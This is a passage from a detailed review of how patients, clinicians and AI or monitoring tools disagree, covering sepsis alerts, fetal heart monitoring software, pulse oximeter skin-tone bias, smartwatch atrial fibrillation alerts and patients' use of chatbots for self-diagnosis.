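People's faith in machines also seems to affect how they respond when an AI system agrees with a doctor. *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?* showed 415 people an online profile of a doctor whose diagnoses matched those of either an AI system or human experts 90% of the time. Neither figure made the doctor seem significantly more credible overall. Among people with little or moderate faith in machines, the figure for AI agreement made the doctor seem less competent and less trustworthy. Doctors therefore cannot count on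 an AI system's agreement to reassure a sceptical patient.

Chen suggests that a doctor could tell patients about a disagreement indirectly, by saying that a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring together. This might alarm patients less, but they could easily miss that the AI had reached a different conclusion. Chen's co-author Sundar recommends explaining possible reasons for the conflict, such as the AI having been trained mostly on people unlike the patient. His approach fits better with the duty of transparency that Pozzi and colleagues describe, provided the doctor has some evidence for the explanation and isn't just looking for an excuse to dismiss the AI.

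### How and when the physician uses AI

Patients also respond to the way a physician uses AI, even if they never learn whether the two agreed. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four eye consultations. In some versions, an AI system only highlighted features in images of the retina (descriptive support). In others, it also suggested a diagnosis (diagnostic support). The physician always made the final decision.

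In the first study, with 489 participants, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 with descriptive support, 5.28 with no AI and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Participants in the diagnostic support group were also more likely to think the physician would overlook their individual circumstances. In written comments, many worried that physicians would rely too heavily on the software, and some wanted the physician to record a diagnosis before looking at the AI's suggestion.

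A second study, with 570 participants, therefore also varied when the physician looked at the AI output, either alongside the medical images or only after making an independent assessment.

| AI support | When the physician saw it | Trust in the decision (1–7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive | Alongside the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
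| Descriptive | After own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic | Alongside the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic | After own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Timing made almost no difference for descriptive support. For diagnostic support, an independent assessment by the physician raised trust by about half a point, and the gap between the two types of support was no longer significant. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a related mock malpractice study in which laypeople were harsher on a physician who rejected correct AI advice without first reading the scan unaided.

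These preferences are sensible because clinicians are less likely to copy an error they have not yet seen. But working in this order takes longer, which reduces one of the main attractions of using AI. It would also produce more open disagreements, since a physician who has stated a diagnosis can no longer quietly change it to match the software.

Willingness to follow the advice changed less than trust did. It did not differ significantly between the groups in the first study. In the second, it was significantly lower than with descriptive support only when participants saw diagnostic support alongside the images. All four consultations ended with a worrying result that needed action, so participants may have preferred to follow the advice even when they disliked how the physician had reached it. Madanay and colleagues' results suggest that doubts about the decision might have had more effect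 on willingness to follow advice to wait.

### What imagined scenarios can show

Written scenarios, or vignettes, let researchers change one detail and hold everything else constant. If participants who read that the physician looked first trust the decision more, the order is very probably the reason. The effect of the order would be hard to establish in real consultations because they differ in so many ways, and it would be unethical to give real patients false results to see how they react.

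The size of an effect is less likely to carry over to real patients. Participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' studies were about 25 years old on average and mostly women, and many were part-time students. Two of the four consultations concerned glaucoma and diabetic eye disease, which are more common in older people. Madanay and colleagues recruited a broad sample of adults rather than the smokers who usually have lung screening. They expect people at higher risk of cancer to find it even harder to accept a radiologist who advises less testing than the AI.

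People imagining themselves as patients also have no history with the doctor. Schaffernak and colleagues deliberately set their scenes in unfamiliar clinics, and many real patients never meet their radiologist. But someone who has trusted the same family doctor for 20 years might react very differently to an AI system that contradicts that doctor. Real patients can also ask questions, request another test or change their minds. Saying that one would follow advice has no consequences for a participant, unlike having a scan or taking a drug.

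People may also pay less attention to how a decision was made than the experiments require. In their second study, Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 108 of the 850 respondents for misidentifying whether the physician had made an assessment before seeing the AI output. The main results held when they included people who had failed such checks, but a busy patient could miss the same detail in a real consultation unless the physician pointed it out.

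Studies of clinicians have some of the same limits. Participants often see far more wrong advice than a well-tested system would produce, and they cannot examine the patient or call a colleague. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of automation bias in a trial with real consultations, by testing whether a classifier could tell which notes came from physicians who had help from a chatbot, PreA. The classifier did little better than chance, and notes written with and without PreA did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

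The trial report calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's output, which seems too strong. The notes could look alike because PreA usually suggested what physicians would have written anyway, and the comparison does not show how they would have responded to a serious error. The comparison does suggest that the large effects of deliberately wrong advice in experiments are a poor guide to how much AI changes ordinary consultations.

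The patient experiments also leave out the most distinctive part of a three-sided dispute, a patient whose own symptoms or measurements conflict with both the physician and the AI. Madanay and colleagues' participants had no such symptoms or measurements. Schaffernak and colleagues gave some of their imagined patients symptoms, but the patients did not dispute the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues' participants discussed their own stress, but the disagreement was about whether a therapy suited them, and neither Dr. Alex nor CareBot contradicted what they felt.

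A better test would vary all three readings by asking watch owners to imagine that they do or do not feel palpitations, that a clinic ECG is normal or abnormal, and that their watch has or has not sent an alert. The eight combinations would cover every pattern of agreement and disagreement. Participants could say how likely they think a rhythm disorder is and, separately, whether they would seek more tests. Their answers would show whether people disregard their own sensations when a doctor and a device both contradict them, or only become less sure what the sensations mean.

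## What happens when hospital monitors and staff disagree

Hospital staff who doubt a monitor often have less freedom than the participants in these experiments, because an alert can come with a protocol for what to do next. The best-documented disputes concern sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But early sepsis is hard to recognise, since a fever or a fast heartbeat can have many other causes.

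### How a sepsis alert works

Older alerts followed fixed rules. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where a pop-up appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for organ dysfunction. Newer systems use trained models. One of the most common in the United States comes from Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records. The current version works as follows:

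1. The software reads the patient's record, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs and procedures.
2. A model converts these data into a risk score from 0 to 100, and recalculates it every 15 minutes.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is above the threshold, staff get an alert. A hospital can silence further alerts about the same patient for some hours.
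5. The hospital's protocol sets the response, which may include an examination, blood tests, antibiotics or fluids into a vein.

A nurse may know that a blood pressure reading used in a sepsis score is wrong, a physician may think another illness explains the score, and either may accept that the patient has sepsis but reject the standard treatment. Hospitals differ in whom they alert first. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* describes one system that sends the main alert to the nurse, who can message the physician if sepsis seems a real concern. The physician sees only a small blue cross in the record.

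Patients can say they feel well or refuse a blood test, but neither can affect the score unless someone enters it in a part of the record that the model reads.

Hospital records are often poor evidence of whether staff disagreed with a monitor. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. An unacknowledged alert could mean that a nurse examined the patient and disagreed, or that the nurse was busy with someone else.

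### How accurate the alerts are

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The likelihood ratio of an alert was therefore 0.33 ÷ 0.17, or about 1.9, so an alert did not quite double the odds of sepsis.

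The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports values from 0.47 to 0.83 across several studies of the first model.

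The first model also depended on what clinicians already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that Epic's model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A physician who saw a high score after prescribing antibiotics might have taken it as confirmation, even though it partly reflected their own decision.

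Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from their figures.

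| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 15 | 20% |

A score of 20 would be above the alert threshold in Michigan but not at the other three systems. The model was most accurate at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, but sepsis was so rare there that four in five alerts were false. Most alerts were false at all four systems, so a nurse who doubted every one would usually be right but would miss every case the alerts detected.

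The absence of an alert is weak evidence that a patient does not have sepsis. At these thresholds, the model missed 40% of the cases in the table. The table also omits patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed reduces the share the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

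Timing also affects who seems to be right. The table treats an alert as correct if sepsis develops at any time later in the stay. At the Oregon hospital, half of the correct alerts came more than ten hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and a quarter came more than three days before. A nurse who examines such a patient and finds no sepsis may be right at the time. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and looked only four hours ahead, between 2% and 4% were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

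Another weakness is that the reference standard depends partly on clinicians' decisions. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. If a physician wrongly dismissed an alert and never treated the infection, the researchers would count the physician as right. An alert could also prompt the orders that define a case, and so be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

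The second version is clearly better, and 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Prompt confirmation and survival

Accuracy matters to patients only if it leads to better treatment. The most encouraging results come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. AHRQ reports that clinicians in an interview study saw it as supporting them in diagnosis and beyond.

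A study published in 2022 examined TREWS at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%, after adjustment for other differences. The American Medical Association reports that these patients also got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner.

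*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes this as evidence that an AI alert can improve patients' outcomes when clinicians respond. The study supports a weaker claim, because nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow response. Patients with typical symptoms may be easier to recognise and treat. A ward with too few nurses may be slow to confirm alerts and to provide other care. Physicians may also leave an alert unconfirmed because the patient is already dying of another disease.

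Such differences can have a large effect. Suppose confirming an alert has no effect on survival, and that 10% of patients with clear signs of sepsis die, compared with 25% of those with unclear signs. If 70% of the promptly confirmed patients had clear signs, 14.5% of that group would die. If only 50% of the patients without prompt confirmation had clear signs, 17.5% of them would die. The gap of three percentage points would be almost as large as the one in the study.

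The researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which should have removed part of any such gap. But they could adjust only for what was in the record, which often omits a physician's impression of the patient. The bias could also run the other way, since staff may respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would hide some of the benefit. All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones and cannot show whether a hospital with TREWS does better than one without it.

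Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of alerts in emergency departments, found that only three of its 11 studies examined what happened to care or patients after hospitals introduced the alerts. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to AI alerts or usual care. With alerts, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without. This is good evidence that the alerts sped up treatment, but faster antibiotics matter only if they improve recovery. Wong and colleagues did not study whether Epic's second model reduces deaths.

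### Nurses who think an alert is wrong

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* tells the story of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived in his emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse followed protocol and told Hart to start fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

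The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment" of its staff. Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the patient. Hart's objection would have stood even if the alert was correct, because the patient could have had sepsis and still needed a different treatment. A more accurate model would therefore not have prevented the dispute, but a protocol requiring nurses to check for kidney failure before giving fluids might have.

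Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, disputed an alert that a patient had sepsis. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, she was sure the alert was wrong and had failed to account for the patient's leukaemia. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for flagged patients, and she needed a physician's approval to override it.

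Her reasoning was plausible but not decisive. Leukaemia can change the white blood cell count, so an abnormal count is weaker evidence of infection in a patient who has it. But leukaemia and its treatment also make serious infections more likely, so sepsis is already more likely before any alert. A rule that brings in a physician is reasonable when wrongly dismissing an alert could kill someone. It works badly if the physician takes an hour to answer, or if the nurse must continue the protocol in the meantime.

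UC Davis Health also tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing in bone marrow transplant patients. Beebe told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and that she often followed them up and found nothing. Nurses had heard that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain, but she pointed out that it didn't measure earlier signs such as slurred speech or difficulty waking. Beebe says nurses noticed deterioration in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health, which stopped using the sensor after about a year, says it tested it alongside existing monitors and found no clear advantage.

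Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Staff have to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that care teams make the decisions and that it tests its systems rigorously. Both accounts could be true, because nurses may be free to decide what an alert means and still have to spend time evaluating it.

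These are individual accounts, mostly from nurses unhappy with the technology, and two of the three work as union representatives or rapid responders with a particular view of the problem. The accounts don't show how often nurses are right when they disagree with an alert. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, advises believing the nurse when nurse and doctor disagree, but he offers no figures either. Hospitals could measure how often nurses are right by recording each objection and the patient's outcome.

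If 13% of patients flagged by Epic's second model develop sepsis, automatically treating all of them is worthwhile only when the benefit to a patient with sepsis is at least 6.7 times the harm to a patient without it (0.87 ÷ 0.13). A bedside examination easily meets that condition, but a large infusion of fluid may not, especially in someone with failing kidneys. It therefore makes sense for a protocol to require a prompt examination after every alert and to leave treatment to a clinician who has seen the patient. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest that a bedside check by a nurse could help separate true alerts from false ones.

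### A trial of computer readings in labour

The largest experiment on adding a machine's reading to hospital care took place in maternity units. During some labours, staff continuously record the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions, and look for patterns which suggest that the baby is short of oxygen. The resulting traces are hard to interpret, so *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Johns and colleagues, 2017) tested whether software could help. The software analysed the trace and displayed a blue, yellow or red alert to show how serious any abnormality was, but did not recommend any action.

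The trial randomly assigned 47,062 women at 24 units in the UK and Ireland to monitoring with or without the software. Staff in both groups could see the trace and interpret it themselves. The main outcome combined deaths with serious signs of harm soon after birth.

Poor outcomes occurred in 172 babies in the software group and 171 in the other, or 0.7% of each. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18% fewer poor outcomes to 25% more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Among children whose families returned a questionnaire at age two, development did not differ significantly between the groups. The software also did not reduce unnecessary intervention, although the researchers had hoped it would.

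One possible explanation is that many alerts were wrong. An expert reviewed 473 traces and judged the last red alert valid in 276 (58%). In another 128, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's. A midwife who doubted one of those alerts would have been right, and could have checked by comparing the trace with the mother's pulse.

The more important explanation seems to be that recognising a problem was rarely the main difficulty. A panel reviewed the care of 71 babies with a poor outcome and signs of oxygen shortage in their blood. It concluded that better care might have changed the outcome for 14 of 35 in the software group and 13 of 36 in the other group. In most of these cases, staff had apparently recognised the abnormality but then managed it badly, and an alert about a problem they already knew of could not correct that.

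The software changed what staff did. They took blood samples from the baby in 10.3% of labours, compared with 9.5% in the control group. Yellow alerts were also less frequent than in the control group, where the researchers ran the software on the traces afterwards. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have responded to early alerts by reducing drugs that strengthen contractions. But these changes did not measurably benefit babies.

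The trial ended in 2013, and a modern model might read the traces more accurately, but it would still need to change what staff do next. The trial's software ignored how long labour had lasted and how quickly it was progressing, both of which affect whether staff should wait or deliver the baby. Adding a recommended action might help only if it took such facts into account, since a fixed response could create the kind of conflict Hart had with his protocol.

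### Breathless patients with a normal oxygen reading

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs different amounts of each depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, so the device can calculate the percentage from the ratio of the two signals. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed in live pigs that skin pigment makes the red signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. When oxygen falls, the signal changes too little and the reading stays too high.

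Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured the error in pulse oximeter readings from 903 patients on ventilators in English intensive care units. They tested five fingertip devices that the National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. They compared each oximeter reading with an arterial blood sample, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of inferring it from ethnicity.

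On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. This difference matters near the cut-offs in the home scheme, which told people to seek medical help at 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements for lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin, depending on the model. With the least accurate device, most such patients with darker skin would therefore not have been told to seek help.

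A normal oxygen reading can be weaker evidence of adequate oxygen in a patient with darker skin than in one with lighter skin. Suppose a breathless patient has a 50% chance of low oxygen, and 90% of people with adequate oxygen get a normal reading, meaning one above 94%. Based on the results for the least accurate device, a normal reading lowers the chance of low oxygen to 23% for a patient with lighter skin, but only to 41% for one with darker skin. A nurse who tells both patients that their oxygen is fine is much more likely to be wrong about the one with darker skin.

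Anxiety, anaemia and heart failure can all cause breathlessness even when oxygen is normal, and patients can have low oxygen without feeling breathless. Breathlessness is still a reason to look for a cause, whatever the device shows. An arterial blood sample can confirm whether oxygen is low. Martin and colleagues studied very ill patients, so the size of the error may differ in people at home. They also did not test the hospitals' own bedside monitors.

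In *Pulse Oximeters*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises people at home to track their symptoms and not rely only on the device. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposes that manufacturers test oximeters on more people with a wider range of skin tones, and that devices that perform comparably across groups carry a prominent label. This guidance is still a draft, and its recommendations are not binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October, so the agency may publish it only if resources permit.

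Manufacturers may also be able to reduce the error. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute it to the range of wavelengths in the light that commercial devices emit, and calculate that single-wavelength sources could minimise it. Until such devices are common, clinicians have a specific reason to believe a patient with dark skin who is struggling despite a normal reading.

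### Patients who cannot speak, and their relatives

Most of Martin and colleagues' patients were on ventilators and could not have told anyone they were short of breath, because ventilated patients have a tube in the airway and are often sedated. If a monitor is wrong about such patients, they cannot report symptoms that contradict it. Babies cannot describe symptoms either. People with delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in serious illness, may speak but give an unreliable account of where they are or what has happened.

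Clinicians should not take a ventilated patient's silence as a report of feeling well. Nurses can look for a grimace, tense muscles or resistance to the ventilator as signs of pain, but heavy sedation can suppress all of these, and drugs that paralyse the muscles eliminate them. A fast heartbeat may then be the only sign, and fever or blood loss could equally cause it. Clinicians can sometimes learn more by treating likely pain and watching for a change, or by lightening sedation until the patient can answer with a nod.

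Staff should not simply disregard what a patient with delirium says. A confused man who wrongly insists that the nurses are poisoning him may still be right that his stomach hurts. Some people with delirium become quiet instead of agitated, and a stranger may think they are resting comfortably.

Relatives can help because they know what is normal for the patient. A daughter who says her father is never this quiet, or a mother who says her baby's cry has changed, is drawing on months or years of observation that aren't available to the staff or the monitor. As an invented example, suppose 2% of children on a ward are seriously deteriorating, and their parents are three times as likely as other parents to say something is wrong. A parent's concern would then raise the probability that the child is deteriorating to about 6%, which is too low to justify a risky treatment but easily high enough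 to justify a doctor examining the child.

Relatives' concern is most informative when the monitor did not prompt it. Parents who are worried even though every reading looks normal may have noticed something the monitor does not measure. But relatives can be wrong, and some patients have nobody at the bedside, so a hospital cannot rely on families to catch its errors.

Concern also has little effect if nobody has to respond to it. Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021 after her parents repeatedly raised concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. England's health service has since introduced Martha's Rule, which lets patients, relatives and staff ask a different team for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse. Relatives who use it do not have to prove that the doctors or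 the monitor are wrong, and the reviewing team still decides what treatment to recommend.

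## What happens when patients bring a device or chatbot to the doctor

A hospital chooses its own monitors and usually writes a protocol for their alerts. When a patient brings in a chatbot's opinion or an alert from their own watch, the doctor has to respond to a system they did not choose and may have no procedure for its output.

### Diagnoses that no doctor ordered

*Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence* (Green, Haase and Spalletta, 2025) draws on interviews with 43 general practitioners (GPs) in Denmark, where GPs control access to many tests and specialists. The GPs found wearable data useful for patients with symptoms or a chronic disease, for example when adjusting a dose. They were more doubtful about heart-rhythm alerts in people who felt well. One called these alerts "unauthorized screening", because patients came in with a diagnosis although the GP had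 ordered no tests.

Another GP had seen several patients whose watches reported possible atrial fibrillation. The practice's system had no way to record the watches' results, so the GP did ECGs, found nothing and referred the patients to a cardiologist for several days of monitoring. A third GP said that self-monitoring causes new worries more often than it settles existing ones, and that it can divert a consultation from something more important.

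GPs mostly see watch owners who are worried enough to make an appointment, so they may overestimate how much anxiety the alerts cause. *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring* (Karregat, Vooijs and colleagues, 2025) is based on patients' own accounts. Eighteen Dutch adults with palpitations spent a week wearing both a smartwatch that records ECGs and a Holter monitor, a portable recorder with electrodes on the chest. Normal results from the watch's software reassured them, but unreadable ones made some feel insecure.

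Two participants got a result suggesting a rhythm disorder. The researchers had told everyone to seek help only if their symptoms warranted it. One called the out-of-hours GP service anyway. The other, a 71-year-old man, felt some anxiety but put his racing heart down to stress and followed the instructions. Karregat and colleagues do not report whether either result was correct, so it is unclear who responded better.

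### Whether treatment helps people without symptoms

The Danish GPs' guidelines recommend offering blood thinners, which lower the risk of stroke but can cause serious bleeding, to patients with documented atrial fibrillation. According to Green and colleagues, the guidelines are based on studies of patients with symptoms. People whose fibrillation was detected only by a device have a lower risk of stroke, which changes the balance between the drugs' benefit and harm.

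Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug prevents two-thirds of strokes in both high-risk and low-risk patients, and causes one serious bleed a year in every 100 patients. If five in 100 would otherwise have a stroke each year, the drug prevents more than three strokes for each bleed it causes. If only one in 100 would, there are fewer strokes to prevent, and the drug causes three bleeds for every two strokes it prevents.

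The Danish LOOP trial tested whether looking for silent atrial fibrillation helps. It enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with risk factors for stroke, and gave some of them an implanted heart monitor. Over five years, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 32% of the people with implants and about 12% of the others, and started blood thinners when they found it. The implants did not significantly reduce strokes or deaths, and bleeding was slightly more common in people who had them.

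Green and colleagues conclude that patients diagnosed this way did not benefit from blood thinners, but LOOP cannot establish that, because it randomly assigned the monitor and not the drug. About 20 in 100 people with implants got a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed. If blood thinners prevented a third of strokes in those 20, and their stroke risk was average, strokes in the whole group would fall by only about 7%, which a trial of this size could easily fail to detect.

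Two trials published in 2023 tested blood thinners in older people whose pacemakers or similar implants had recorded short episodes of atrial fibrillation. In NOAH-AFNET 6, edoxaban did not significantly reduce a combined measure of strokes, other clots and cardiovascular deaths, and it increased bleeding. In ARTESiA, the yearly rate of strokes and other clots was 0.78% with apixaban and 1.24% with aspirin, but the rate of major bleeding was 1.71% with apixaban and 0.94% with aspirin. For every 1,000 people treated with apixaban instead of aspirin for a year, that means about five fewer strokes or clots and eight more major bleeds. A patient could reasonably accept or refuse the drug, depending on how much more they fear a disabling stroke than a bleed.

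Blood thinners seem to prevent some strokes in people with device-detected fibrillation, but the benefit is small even in older people with implants. It is probably smaller for a healthy 45-year-old with a watch. Green and colleagues report that current guidelines set a higher threshold for treating fibrillation that only a device has detected.

Green and colleagues also complain more broadly that companies sell detection first and leave others to find out later whether it helps, which they call a "temporal disruption of evidence". The Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 people, but it had no comparison group and tested only whether the watch's notifications were accurate. Even a perfectly accurate watch could lead to unnecessary treatment if many of the episodes it finds are harmless. Green and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the sale of watches as wellness products outside the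 rules for medical devices. Some features do fall under those rules, such as Apple's hypertension alerts, which the FDA cleared. But a feature can be accurate enough for clearance without evidence that its users live longer or have fewer strokes.

### Cardiologists who diagnose from the watch

Some cardiologists act on data from a patient's wearable without confirming it. *Wearables in Wales* (Barrington, Yousef and Subbe, 2024) surveyed all 102 consultant cardiologists in Wales in November 2022, and 25 replied. Eleven (44%) had diagnosed atrial fibrillation from a patient's wearable alone, and ten of those had then prescribed a blood thinner or changed the patient's medication without further tests. None of the 25 knew of any local guidelines on the practice.

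The percentages are weak evidence about Welsh cardiologists in general, because those interested in wearables were probably more likely to reply. The true share could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 77 who did not reply had ever made such a diagnosis, to 86%, if all of them had. Still, the survey shows that at least some specialists were starting treatment based on data from a consumer device.

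Under European cardiology guidance, doctors can diagnose atrial fibrillation from a wearable's ECG tracing if it lasts at least 30 seconds. The guidelines of NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales, did not support using consumer devices this way. A cardiologist can judge the tracing independently rather than rely on the device's alert. A GP may find this harder, since primary care physicians in a study by Avidan and colleagues missed about a quarter of the atrial fibrillation on smartwatch ECGs.

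An earlier international survey of 539 cardiologists, wEHRAbles 2, found that 83% would diagnose atrial fibrillation from a wearable's ECG. Barrington and colleagues describe this as much higher than their own 44%, and note that most of the earlier respondents were heart-rhythm specialists. The questions also differed, and a cardiologist who would accept a watch's tracing may never have had to rely on one alone.

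Most of the Welsh respondents had also run into problems with wearables. One described a patient who fainted because their heart briefly stopped beating. A Holter monitor recorded the pause, but the patient's wearable missed it. If a patient reports fainting and their wearable shows nothing, the doctor should believe the patient and keep looking for a cause.

### Chatbots before and after the consultation

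A chatbot interprets what the patient types, which may include symptoms, test results or what a doctor has said, but unlike a watch it takes no measurements. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 adults in China, two-thirds of them aged 18 to 25, who had used chatbots to make sense of symptoms. They typically turned to a chatbot when a symptom was bothersome but did not seem to justify a hospital visit, or when it started at night.

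Most interviewees said that using AI had strengthened their trust in physicians or left it intact. Sometimes the chatbot explained a diagnosis that a hurried doctor had not. In other cases the chatbot and the doctor agreed. One person with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news, but both attributed the pain to recent eating habits, and the patient became more willing to accept the doctor's view.

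A chatbot could also help a patient express a preference. One participant had a flare-up of gum disease late at night and learned from a chatbot that irrigation (rinsing out the infected area) might be an alternative to pulling the tooth. The next day the dentist recommended extraction. The patient was afraid of it and asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. The disagreement was about treatment, and the dentist learned of the fear only when the patient raised the alternative.

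Many participants hid their use of AI and presented its suggestions as their own. One worried that the doctor would "think I didn't trust him and then treat me differently." Those who mentioned it generally said doctors responded well and gave fuller explanations. Ding and Wang suggest that patients expect more resistance than they would meet. That may be right, but patients probably choose to tell doctors who seem approachable, so those who hid their use might have had a worse reception.

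When patients hide their AI use, agreement between the doctor and the chatbot is also harder to interpret. If a chatbot suggests a diagnosis and the patient then tells the doctor mainly about the symptoms that fit it, the doctor may reach the same diagnosis partly because of how the patient described the problem. Ding and Wang found that patients often treated such agreement as independent confirmation, although the doctor's opinion may largely repeat the chatbot's. A doctor who knew about the chatbot could ask about symptoms it had not mentioned.

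### A disagreement about shingles

Serious disagreements were rare in the interviews. In one case, a chatbot suggested that a participant's radiating pain could be shingles, a viral infection of a nerve that usually causes a rash. The first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second physician later confirmed that shingles can cause radiating pain, and no breast disease was found. The participant lost some trust in the first physician.

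The patient's loss of trust is understandable but not entirely fair. Checking for breast disease may have been sensible given what the first physician knew, and a negative result does not make the test a mistake. The physician might have kept the patient's trust by saying that shingles was possible and explaining why the breast examination should come first. The patient still relied on physicians for the final diagnosis. Other interviewees whose chatbot and doctor disagreed usually asked questions or saw another doctor.

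### Why the survey cannot show cause

Ding and Wang surveyed 546 people in China who had both used AI for a health question and seen a health professional in the previous six months. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents' average trust was 3.82 for physicians as a source of health information, 3.66 for chatbots and 3.26 for search engines. Respondents who rated AI's explanations more highly also tended to trust physicians more, with a correlation of 0.49. In the statistical model, part of this association was linked to how often respondents reported that AI and physicians seemed to agree, and how much they said AI helped them understand their physicians' reasoning.

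This survey was cross-sectional, meaning it measured everything at one time, so it cannot show whether good experiences with AI increased trust in physicians. Trust could instead affect the reported experiences, because people who already trust their doctor may notice agreement more than conflict. A third factor could also influence both answers. For example, if some people tend to give higher ratings than others, and this tendency correlates at 0.7 with each answer, the two answers would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 even if neither affected the other.

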